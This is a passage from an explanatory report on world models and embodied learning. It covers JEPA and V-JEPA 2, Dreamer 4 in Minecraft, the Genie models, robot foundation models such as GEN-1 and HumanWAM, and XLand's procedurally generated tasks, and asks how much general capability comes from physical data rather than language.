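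There is an easy way to cheat. If the encoder produced the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. A generator can't do this, because the pixels it has to match are fixed. JEPA training has two safeguards. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that the training algorithm treats the target as fixed, so it can't reduce the error by making the target easier. The target also comes from Ē, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights:

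new Ē = αĒ + (1 − α)E

If α is 0.999, for example, each training step moves the copy a thousandth of the way towards the current encoder, so the target can't quickly become constant even if the encoder's output does.

These safeguards work in practice but don't rule out the cheat, which would still give a loss of zero. *LeVJEPA* (2026) attempts to train video models without such heuristics. *MotionJEPA* (2026) addresses a related failure, the collapse of features over time, by making the model capture visual changes.

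A model that leaves out what is unpredictable can also lose important information, such as whether the car in front will brake. V-JEPA 2's predictor gives only one answer, which under this loss tends towards the median of the possible outcomes, even if the car will either stop dead or carry on. *VJEPA* (2026), a similarly named variant, makes probabilistic predictions instead. The summary is not necessarily shorter than the input either. For a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, V-JEPA 2's encoder produces about 360,000 numbers, nearly twice as many as the frame has colour values.

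### A million hours without captions

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reports that the original V-JEPA learned to recognise actions from feature prediction alone. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues increased the training data from two million to 22 million samples. These included more than a million hours of video, much of it from YouTube, and a million photographs. The model received no captions or transcripts, so any text it saw was mainly writing visible in the footage.

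The researchers filtered their largest source of training video for scenes resembling four smaller collections of human activity, and tests for the finished model came from all four. They kept the test videos out of the training footage, but good results on those tests are still weaker evidence of broad ability than they would be for a model trained on unfiltered video.

To test recognition, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its output, using labelled examples. On Something-Something v2, where the task is to identify the action in short clips of people handling objects, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, and 77.3% at higher resolution. InternVideo2, a video model trained largely by matching clips with text, scored 69.7%. On ImageNet, where the task is to identify the object in a photograph, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.6% and SigLIP2, which learned from captioned images, scored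 88.0%. The models differed in training data as well as method, but the pattern makes sense because captions usually include the names of objects but much less detail about how they move.

V-JEPA 2 was also good at predicting what people would do next. It was given first-person footage of someone cooking, ending one second before a new action began. A classifier then made five guesses from 3,568 possible actions, such as washing the sink. The right action was among the five 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The previous best system, which contained a language model and had eight billion weights to V-JEPA 2's one billion, scored 27.6%. Accuracy fell when V-JEPA 2 had to predict further ahead.

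Training V-JEPA 2 took little computing by current standards. Assran and colleagues estimate that training the largest version at full resolution throughout would have taken about 60 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. By using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training, they cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years. Even if the chip ran at full speed the whole time, that is roughly 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a moratorium. So if V-JEPA 2 can't do something, that is only weak evidence that a much larger model of the same kind couldn't do it.

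The researchers used language only in the question-answering experiments, where they connected the encoder to a language model. In the final version they used Meta's Llama 3.1 and 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. The combined system got 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, but its text exposure counts as inherited. In a more controlled comparison, the researchers changed only the frozen encoder. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% across several tests, against 49.1% for the best encoder trained with captions. This agrees with what Fan and colleagues found for still images, but the rival encoders had learned from images, which put them at a disadvantage on questions about motion.

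### Moving a cup

V-JEPA 2 can fill in missing video, but it can't predict what a robot's commands will do. To add this ability, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Each action was seven numbers giving the changes in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and the predictor received no rewards or descriptions of the task. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, has the same incidental exposure as V-JEPA 2.

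To give the robot a task, a person shows it a photograph of the result. The encoder summarises both the photograph and the current camera image, and the planner searches for the actions a₁ … a_T that minimise

distance = ‖P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where z and z_goal are the two summaries, s is the current state of the gripper, and P predicts what the summary will be after the actions. The search starts with random actions, keeps those that end nearest the goal, tries new ones similar to them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes another picture and plans again.

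The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier robot model that learns by imitating recorded movements. They fine-tuned Octo to work from goal images. Each figure in the table averages ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
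| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Differences of 10 or 15 percentage points mean little with 20 attempts, so chance may explain why the robot seems better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one. But the advantage over Octo on most tasks is too large to dismiss as chance. That result is impressive for a model trained on so little robot data and working in unfamiliar rooms.

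The robot planned only a short way ahead. In a comparison with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, it planned one action at a time with either model, moving the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. This isn't enough to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, because closing the gripper hardly makes the scene look more like the goal picture of the cup in its new place. The researchers therefore gave the robot three photographs to work towards in turn, each for a fixed number of steps: the cup in the gripper, near its destination and in place.

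Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are a hundred sequences of two actions and ten billion sequences of ten actions. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. Relying on goal images is a more basic limitation if the aim is general capability, because a photograph can show where a cup should go but can't specify a proof that nobody has found yet.

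The comparison with Cosmos does show an advantage of predicting summaries. Choosing each action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos, even though V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many candidates. With Cosmos, the robot reached the right position 80% of the time but never picked up an object and placed it. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos to control the robot themselves, and as far as they knew nobody had used it for robot control before, so a team that specialised in Cosmos might have got better results.

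V-JEPA 2.1 is a follow-up that concentrates on dense features, meaning information about each part of the picture. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) credits it to Lorenzo Mur-Labadia and colleagues. According to AgentWiki, LeCun's team also published LeWorldModel in March 2026, a JEPA world model that learns everything from raw pixels in one training run, without a separately trained encoder.

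### Practising in an imagined Minecraft

An agent can also practice in a world model, as a pilot does in a flight simulator, and then act without searching through possible futures each time. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which was trained this way and learned Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game itself during training. Its hardest task was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to cut wood, make progressively better tools, and search underground.

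Dreamer 4's world model generates compressed frames one at a time by removing noise, guided by the earlier frames and the player's actions. Each frame takes only four denoising steps, so the model can run at the speed of the game on a single chip.

Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict 2,541 hours of gameplay that OpenAI had paid people to record.
2. The network learned to imitate the players' actions on 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
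3. The agent practised inside the world model. Starting from a recorded moment, it chose actions, the model generated the frames that followed, and the reward predictor scored the result. Training then made actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, while keeping the agent fairly close to how people played.

Hafner and colleagues then ran each agent for an hour of game time in each of 1,000 new Minecraft worlds. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which the agent obtained each item. "Imitation only" is Dreamer 4 without the third stage. The Gemma 3 agent started from a Google model pretrained on text and images, and the last agent started from random weights. Both learned by imitation.

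| Item | Dreamer 4 | Imitation only | Gemma 3 | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 |
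| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Practice in the world model made the agent much better at obtaining the hard items, with almost no change for the easy ones. It raised the success rate for an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time needed from 17 minutes to about 13. This is good evidence that the model was accurate enough for the agent to learn something from it that it hadn't learned in the imitation stage. Dreamer 4 still found diamonds in only 7 of the 1,000 worlds, or about one in 40 of those where it had made an iron pickaxe.

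The comparison with Gemma 3 bears on whether language is necessary. Starting from Gemma, which had learned from text and images, was far better than starting from scratch. Starting from a world model trained only on Minecraft footage was better still, even though Gemma had learned from much more data. The comparison covers only Minecraft, so it can't show which model would be better preparation for a task that neither had seen.

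Hafner and colleagues also gave Dreamer 4 its long-term plan, a fixed sequence of 25 steps that starts with mining ten logs, making planks and making a crafting table, and ends with the diamond. The agent learned how to do each step. The training method helps to explain why it needed the sequence. The researchers discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per action, at 20 actions a second, so a reward one minute away counted for about 3% of an immediate one, and a reward 20 minutes away for practically nothing. They list finding such intermediate goals automatically as future work.

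Dreamer 4 received the steps as code numbers, not words, so its exposure to text is incidental, limited to whatever writing appeared on the game's screens. Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, had even less exposure. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds by playing the game itself, with no human recordings. It saw the game at 64 by 64 pixels, too coarse for reading much, which puts it at or very near the lowest grade. Its task was also easier, because it received its inventory as data and could make items with a single command.

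### How many hours need commands?

The case for learning from video depends on the model needing few recordings that include commands. Hafner and colleagues tested this by training the world model on all 2,541 hours of gameplay while hiding the players' commands for most of it. They scored how closely its predictions matched real footage, with 0% set to the result of a model that saw no commands and 100% to that of a model that saw all of them.

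With commands for only ten hours of footage, the model scored 53% on a pixel-by-pixel measure and 75% on a measure of visual structure. With commands for 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it scored 85% and 100%. It could also apply what it had learned about commands to new surroundings. Minecraft's Nether and End regions look quite unlike its ordinary landscape. A model trained on footage of all three, but with commands only for the ordinary landscape, scored 76% and 80% in the other two.

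These results strongly suggest that silent video can supply most of what a world model must learn, at least within one game. But the agent that found diamonds had learned from the complete set of commands, so the experiment doesn't show that 100 hours of commands would be enough to train a good player. The model also needed footage of the new regions, and its predictions for the Nether were poor when the researchers left that footage out. Kang and colleagues' generators also did badly outside the range of their training data.

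Accuracy over longer periods is a problem too. In another test, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. Dreamer 4 simulated 14 of them well enough for the person to finish, compared with five for Oasis, the best earlier model of Minecraft. But its predictions use only the last 9.6 seconds, so a player who turns away from a house for ten seconds may not find the same house on turning back. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes change for no reason.

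### Genie and worlds made to order

Google DeepMind's Genie models cover a much wider range of worlds. The first, from 2024, learned to respond to a player's actions without labelled action data, according to *Genie (AI model)*. It inferred a small set of possible actions from how one frame changed into the next. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes how Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a world from a written prompt and lets a user move through it at 24 frames a second, with details staying consistent for minutes. To do this, it takes into account up to a minute of what came before, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

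Genie 3 can simulate a wide range of worlds but offers only camera movement and one general "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not test it on their Minecraft tasks. Google let one of its game-playing agents, SIMA, pursue goals in Genie 3's worlds. Genie 3 was not given the goals and only simulated the results of each action, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. In May 2026 the Genie team compared the state of world models to that of language models in 2021, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*.

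Google announced the current version, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 and opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It adds sound, including characters who talk, and relies much more on language models. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page credits Gemini Omni with keeping the worlds realistic and other Gemini models with the reasoning that keeps them coherent. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the frames, plans a series of steps and checks whether each has happened. The language model therefore does the planning, while the world model generates the environment in which the plan is carried out.

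The grade of text exposure therefore rises over the series. The first Genie's was incidental, Genie 3's is at least paired because it follows written prompts, and Genie 4's is inherited. Google acknowledges that, even with Gemini's help, objects can change or disappear during longer sessions. Popular AI reports that viewers of the launch videos noticed a square castle tower turn round and a motorcyclist gain a helmet. The launch material included no measurements of physical accuracy that outsiders could repeat, so nobody can say how well an agent trained in these worlds would perform outside them.

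### LeCun's bet

LeCun thinks a model used for control need only predict what matters for choosing an action, so generating realistic video is wasteful. The results so far partly support this view. V-JEPA 2-AC was much faster and more successful than Cosmos at moving objects. But Dreamer 4 predicts full frames and is still fast and useful for training an agent, which suggests that generative models are better suited to control than AMI's launch statement implies. Minecraft may be an easier test for them, since its blocky world contains less unpredictable detail than a street.

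AMI has so far published little that would help answer this question. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, but by August it had released only theoretical papers, with no model weights or demonstrations, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. LeCun told the BBC in July that the company would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public release is May 2028, though its author admits to believing in language models. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says world models complement language models rather than replace them.

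In October, AMI researchers produced a paper on H-JEPA, which extends the architecture beyond a single timescale. Unlike this paper, most earlier ones by the company's staff had ties to previous employers such as Meta (French Tech Journal, 2026). Assran and colleagues had named hierarchical prediction as a promising way to handle longer tasks. A high-level model might predict that the cup will be in the gripper and then on the shelf, while a low-level model works out the movements in between. If that worked, the robot could set its own intermediate goals without needing people to supply photographs of them.

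## Do robot models trained on physical experience generalise?

Most robot models turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, without searching through possible futures before each move as V-JEPA 2-AC does. They learn to do this from recordings of people or robots doing similar things. Companies now have hundreds of thousands of hours of such recordings, so these models are a good place to look for general capability from physical experience. Developers build them in three main ways, which differ in what the network learned before training on the recordings.

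### Three recipes

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a model already trained on images and text from the web, so VLAs such as OpenVLA and π0 have inherited exposure to text. Developers then train each VLA on recordings of robots, each paired with an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". OpenVLA is built around Meta's Llama 2 language model, according to *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026). It divides the range of each motor command into small steps, gives each step its own token, and predicts these tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words. π0, from Levine's company Physical Intelligence, adds a second network, called an action expert, which turns random noise into a short sequence of motor commands, much as a video generator turns noise into footage.

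A world action model, such as UniWAM, starts from a video generator and learns to predict future video and motor commands together. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recounts an argument by UniWAM's developers that a VLA learns physics only from robot actions. A video generator has already been trained on many videos of objects falling, folding and spilling. But that training usually pairs the videos with text, and the generator often includes components already trained on text.

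The third recipe is to train a network from random weights on records of physical interaction. Only this recipe could in principle avoid language altogether, but the phrase "from scratch" has to be checked in each paper, because it can describe models that would count as inherited. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), the "from-scratch" VLAs start with pretrained vision-language weights and lack only earlier training on robot data. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026), the phrase describes a new action network attached to a frozen vision-language model.

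### Half a million hours of handwork

The company Generalist AI has taken the third recipe furthest. It introduced GEN-0 in November 2025. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a training corpus of 270,000 hours from homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. GEN-1 followed in April 2026, trained on over half a million hours, or about 57 years of continuous work. The performance figures for both models come from the company itself.

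People recorded the data by wearing cheap devices at work, where their tasks ranged from peeling potatoes to threading bolts. Generalist AI says that neither base model was pretrained on any robot data, although the company had earlier listed robots among the hardware it used to collect data. When GEN-1 learns a task on a robot, it is therefore also adapting to the robot's body.

To measure the value of pretraining, the company pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of data and then trained each copy on the same tasks. It compared the movements that each copy predicted with the movements in recordings it hadn't seen. The error on a given task followed a power law:

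L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded action sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the task. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−α. If α were 0.2, doubling the data would cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data.

A law like this is useful for deciding how much data to buy, but it predicts errors in movement, not whether the robot will complete a task. A robot can fold a box despite small errors in every movement, or fail because a single bad movement makes it drop the box. The formula also lets the error fall towards zero as data grows, which can't continue indefinitely. Two people will fold the same shirt differently, so some error in predicting their movements will remain.

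Model size mattered too. A version with one billion weights stopped improving early in pretraining, while versions with six and seven billion kept improving. If that holds for other robot models, many academic experiments have used networks too small to show the effect of more data.

GEN-0 still needed a lot of training on each task. It reached its highest success rates, up to 99% on some tasks, after training on more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data for each of the results below.

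| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The company's headline claim, a rise in average success from 64% to 99%, matches the average of just these three tasks. It concedes that some other tasks did not reach such rates. The rise also cannot be attributed to the extra data alone, because GEN-1 had more computing, new ways of running the model, and reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence for physical pretraining, since it compares GEN-0 with a version of the same model without that pretraining.

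The models' training included at least some language, paired with physical data. The GEN-0 recordings have labels in words, and Generalist AI's scaling experiments trained the model on tasks with written instructions. The company says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own data, but does not specify whether the parts that handle images or instructions had any earlier training. Still, a label such as "fold the box" carries no information about how hard to press the cardboard, so the models must have learned most of their dexterity from the movements.

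### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, the company reported that a newer version, GEN-1.5, could learn in context. Someone performs a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, the recording goes into the model's memory, and the robot then tries the task. The technology site tbreak reports that the demonstration lasts between 3 and 12 seconds and that the model's inputs also include language.

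Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% across ten tasks, including twisting the lid off a jar. Ten small updates to the weights, using five minutes of recordings per task, raised the average to 83%. The company had not trained the model specifically to learn from demonstrations.

One of its two proposed explanations, as IoT Tech News reports them, resembles Chan and colleagues' finding that repetitive and uneven data led networks trained on handwritten characters to learn in context. The other is that physical work is naturally cyclical, and a model that has learned to continue a cycle can treat the demonstration as the first repetition. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on language.

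The model can also improvise. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that researchers taught a robot to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat and swept with that. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. But according to the article, the company thinks a demonstration mostly prompts the model to do something it can almost do already, and that a few seconds of footage could not teach a robot to grip.

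Roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that demonstrations suit robots better than words. One demonstration shows where the milk goes, which the instruction "Put away the groceries" leaves out. This is a good reason to think language matters less for household work than for office work. But demonstrations require someone who can already do the task, and a single demonstration can't express a condition such as "only if the box is undamaged".

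### From human video to robot hands

For *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, most of it from the internet. The clips come with estimated hand movements and text descriptions, many written by a language model. Eight numbers describe each hand: three for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The same eight numbers can describe a robot's gripper, so the model can learn from human hands and then control a robot.

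The model HumanWAM-Vanilla starts from the weights of Wan2.2, an open video generator that takes text prompts. Its developers describe its pretraining as purely human video, but it inherits exposure to text from Wan, whose text encoder is a language model.

In their scaling experiments, the researchers pretrained on between 100 and 50,000 hours, then gave every version the same 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks. Success rose with the logarithm of the hours:

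success rate = a + b log₁₀(hours)

In an early design, each tenfold increase in pretraining hours raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points in the scenes used for the demonstrations and by 16 points when the background and table surface changed. A better design succeeded 87% to 89% of the time in the familiar scenes, regardless of the amount of pretraining. With changed surfaces, its success rate rose from 49.1% at 100 hours to 73.2% at 50,000. If that trend continued, reaching 90% would take roughly four million hours. Collecting that much data is conceivable, since Ma and colleagues cite another project, Dyna-2, that used a million hours.

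More hours of training data helped most when they also added new tasks and places, as the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues would suggest. Variety may also explain why 1,000 hours of human video prepared the model better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings, with success rates of 48.2% and 45.6% respectively when surfaces were changed.

Video alone was much less useful. When the researchers trained the model on 1,000 hours of footage without having it predict hand movements, it succeeded in 13.0% of the trials with changed surfaces, and longer training hardly helped. Adding hand movements for half the footage raised the rate to 34.8%. Dreamer 4's world model needed commands for only a small part of its footage, but controlling a robot may take far more examples of actions than predicting frames does.

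The gains carried over to a real two-armed robot, which stacked paper cups, folded towels, put things in a drawer and tidied a desk. Each figure in the table is an average over 40 attempts.

| Conditions | Without human video | With 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| New tablecloth, new lighting or both | 2.5% | 67.5% |

Training on human video clearly made the robot much less sensitive to changes in its surroundings. Without it, even a new tablecloth, a small change by human standards, can impair a robot's performance.

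A second model, HumanWAM-Goal, attempts tasks without any demonstrations. It receives an instruction and a picture of the desired result. Training on 14,600 hours of robot recordings gave it an average success rate of 20.0% across 20 real tasks, and adding 45,900 hours of human data raised this to 30.5%. The model relies on a frozen vision-language model to read its instructions, and in simulated tests OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 drew the goal pictures, so some of the interpretation of each task took place outside the robot model.

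### Robots the model has never seen

Two companies released world action models that autumn and made broader claims for them. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes Dream-1, which can control many two-armed robots it was not trained on, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years earlier. The tasks included folding a shirt and putting an egg into the empty space in a carton. The team's previous model, DreamZero, needed about 30 minutes of recordings to adapt to a new robot.

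Dream-1's ability to work on unfamiliar robots without such recordings is an important advance, because new data would otherwise have to be collected for every new machine. But Dream Labs chose which examples to publish, so they show what the model can do but not how often it fails. The company calls the results "early signs". The model is also limited to robots with two arms and simple grippers, which all move in broadly similar ways.

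Runway, a company known for video generators, released its Praxis-1 model with open weights in November. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a success rate of 46.2% over 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark, compared with 28.0% for the vision-language-action model π0.5. After further training on a Google robot absent from its original data, Praxis-1 succeeded in 80.0% of trials on another benchmark, compared with 52.4% for the model Google had built for that robot. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a more modest test on a partner's humanoid, which cleared a disordered pile of planks six times out of ten after 30 minutes of examples.

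Runway argues that ordinary web video can replace expensive robot footage in pretraining. In Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), models pretrained on one or the other placed objects with almost the same average error, 16.1 and 16.0 centimetres. This suggests the two sources are equally good, but an error of 16 centimetres is large enough to miss a plate. Dream-1 and Praxis-1 both take written instructions, so their training included at least some text paired with other data.

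### What the starting weights contribute

These models differ in size, data and design, so comparing their scores can't show what language contributes. Better evidence comes from studies that keep the robot training the same and change the starting weights. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that a model starting from random weights did substantially worse on every benchmark than one starting from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on video also predicted robot footage far better than one that started from random weights, although better prediction does not guarantee more success at tasks.

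But a comparison with random weights can't show whether the pretraining has to include language. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer by applying one training recipe to several kinds of pretrained network, including DINOv2, an image model trained without text. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks, and LIBERO-Plus varies the lighting, camera, wording and other conditions.

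| Starting network | Earlier training | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | Images without text | 96.3% | 70.4% |
| Wan2.2 | Video generation from text | 98.2% | 64.5% |
| Ovis-U1 | Image generation and editing from text | 96.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Images and text | 96.6% | 81.1% |

Under familiar conditions, the network that learned to see without text did almost exactly as well as the vision-language model. Some kind of pretraining still mattered, because the Wan network never got above 84.4% on LIBERO when it started from random weights. These results suggest that a robot's skill at handling objects doesn't depend much on language, but they don't show that it can do without language completely, since the DINOv2 version used a separate text encoder to read its instructions.

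The vision-language model beat DINOv2 by almost 11 points under changed conditions. Language may have helped it recognise the same object in a new setting, but the model also had nearly seven times as many weights as DINOv2. Yu and colleagues caution that differences in design prevent a clean comparison of pretraining.

When Yu and colleagues reworded the instructions, the version built on Qwen succeeded 71.7% of the time and the one built on Wan 92.6%. Yet one would expect a vision-language model to do best at following instructions, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* lists this among the strengths of VLAs. Training on a small set of robot instructions may have made Qwen worse at interpreting other wordings, but this is only a guess. Starting with a language model evidently doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep the language model's knowledge.

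The case for language is stronger when robots face unfamiliar objects. Google's RT-2, an early VLA, could handle objects and symbols that never appeared in its robot data. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) treats this as the standard evidence that knowledge from the web carries over to robots. A robot can learn from movement how to grasp a toy dinosaur, but not that people call it a dinosaur. On this evidence, language mainly helps robots work out what people want and which object they mean, while physical data supplies most of the skill needed to carry out the task.

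### More recordings or more practice

Experts disagree about what is holding robots back. In his November 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues that robot models will develop as language models did. He expects imitating recordings to give them broad ability, but thinks only reinforcement learning will make them reliable, because people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, so he expects developers to recreate real places in conventional simulators, let robots practise there and then return them to the real world.

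Levine put more weight on real experience in his 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that once robots are useful enough for people to put them to work, they will gather data that improves them. He expected simulation to become more valuable after models had learned a lot from the real world.

GEN-1 partly supports both views. Its pretraining used real recordings, and its most reliable results came after it had also learned from its own attempts. Vedder's route would probably be faster if it worked, because simulated practice mostly needs computing power, while real practice needs robots, space and time. But he admits that nobody has yet made reinforcement learning work well enough for robots, and simulators still model things like cloth and liquids poorly. Both men think the main shortage is of experience, not text.

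### From the kitchen to the whiteboard

These models are quite broad by the standards of robotics, but almost everything they do is handling objects within reach. Even within that range, new tasks are hard. RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, includes some that the models are given no demonstrations of. On those tasks, HumanWAM-Vanilla succeeded 1.5% of the time, and none of the 13 other models that Ma and colleagues compared exceeded 3.6%. Eight of the 13 were VLAs, so starting from a language model did not solve the problem.

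Their ability to adapt is more impressive. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 can learn many short physical tasks about as quickly as a person can show them, and succeeds in most attempts after a single demonstration. Nine months earlier, the company needed hundreds of hours of task recordings to get its best results. The tasks and success rates differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the rate of progress.

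Robot models show no sign of comparably broad generalisation. Some RoboDojo tasks require a robot to remember what it saw earlier or to add and subtract. HumanWAM-Vanilla scored 6% on the memory tasks, which its developers attribute to the lack of a special component for memory or reasoning. They may be right, since a VLA called DM0.5 scored 47%. But better memory would not enable a robot to do algebra.

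Language models have also started to control robots. GPT-6 Astra can do basic tasks on robots without specific training, which Vedder attributes to the first-person human video and robot recordings that OpenAI included in its pretraining. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that in a small test by the data company Toloka, the model picked out and handled the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software, and cost about $5 per attempt. Developers have therefore extended a model trained on text to physical work, but none of the models trained mainly on physical work has been extended to mathematics or programming. Hardly anyone has tried to do this, so it is weaker evidence against physical data than it may seem.

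## Do agents trained across many generated game worlds become general?

Agents can practice in simulation without robots, and a program can generate new worlds faster than any agent could use them up. DeepMind has taken this idea furthest with XLand, a simulated 3D world with billions of different tasks. Its agents learned without any human language.

### How a program writes a task

In a procedurally generated environment, a program generates the layout, objects and goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of XLand, where each task combines a world, a game and up to two other players.

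The program makes a world by laying floor tiles and ramps on a grid, following rules that keep neighbouring tiles connected. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The program then adds the players and a set of objects, which come in three colours and four shapes. Each player also gets one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or another player for three seconds.

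The game gives each player a goal built from simple conditions that are either true or false, such as near(purple sphere, yellow cube). A goal can offer several options joined by "or", each made up of conditions joined by "and". In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not see(opponent, me). From about 200 conditions, the program can generate more than 10¹⁸ goals with up to three options of three conditions each.

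The reward at any moment is

r(s) = max over options [ min over conditions φ(s) ]

where s is the current state of the world and φ(s) is 1 if a condition is true and 0 if it is false. The player therefore earns 1 whenever every condition in at least one option is true, and otherwise earns nothing.

One of the test tasks has a single option with three conditions:

near(black cube, purple cube) and near(yellow cube, purple cube) and not near(black cube, yellow cube)

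If the agent pushes all three cubes into a heap, the first two conditions are true and the third is false, so the reward is min(1, 1, 0) = 0. If it puts them in a row with the purple cube in the middle, the reward is min(1, 1, 1) = 1. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent can earn a point at each step. An agent that completed the row after 50 seconds and left it alone would earn about 525 points.

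The finished agent did roughly that. It brought the cubes together, looked at them, and kept rearranging them until they formed the row after about 50 seconds, then stopped. The agent can't see its reward while playing, so it must have recognised from the picture that it had succeeded. But it seems to have found the answer by trial and error, whereas a person would probably have worked it out first.

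The agent receives its goal as a code. In the later version of XLand, each condition in the goal has six entries: whether it is negated, which relation it uses, and the colour and shape of two objects. By the grades set out earlier, this agent has no text exposure. But people chose the relations, so the agent had to learn what each code meant without having to work out which relations were worth encoding. Relations such as "near" and "hold" are the sort of ready-made abstraction that Lupyan and colleagues think language supplies.

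### Five generations of agents

Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent much, so Stooke and colleagues filtered them. Before training the agent on a task, they had the agent and a player that moved at random each attempt it ten times. They kept the task only if the agent seldom scored highly but usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. The tasks that passed this filter became harder as the agent improved. Without the filter, the score the agent could reach on 90% of tasks was about 65% lower.

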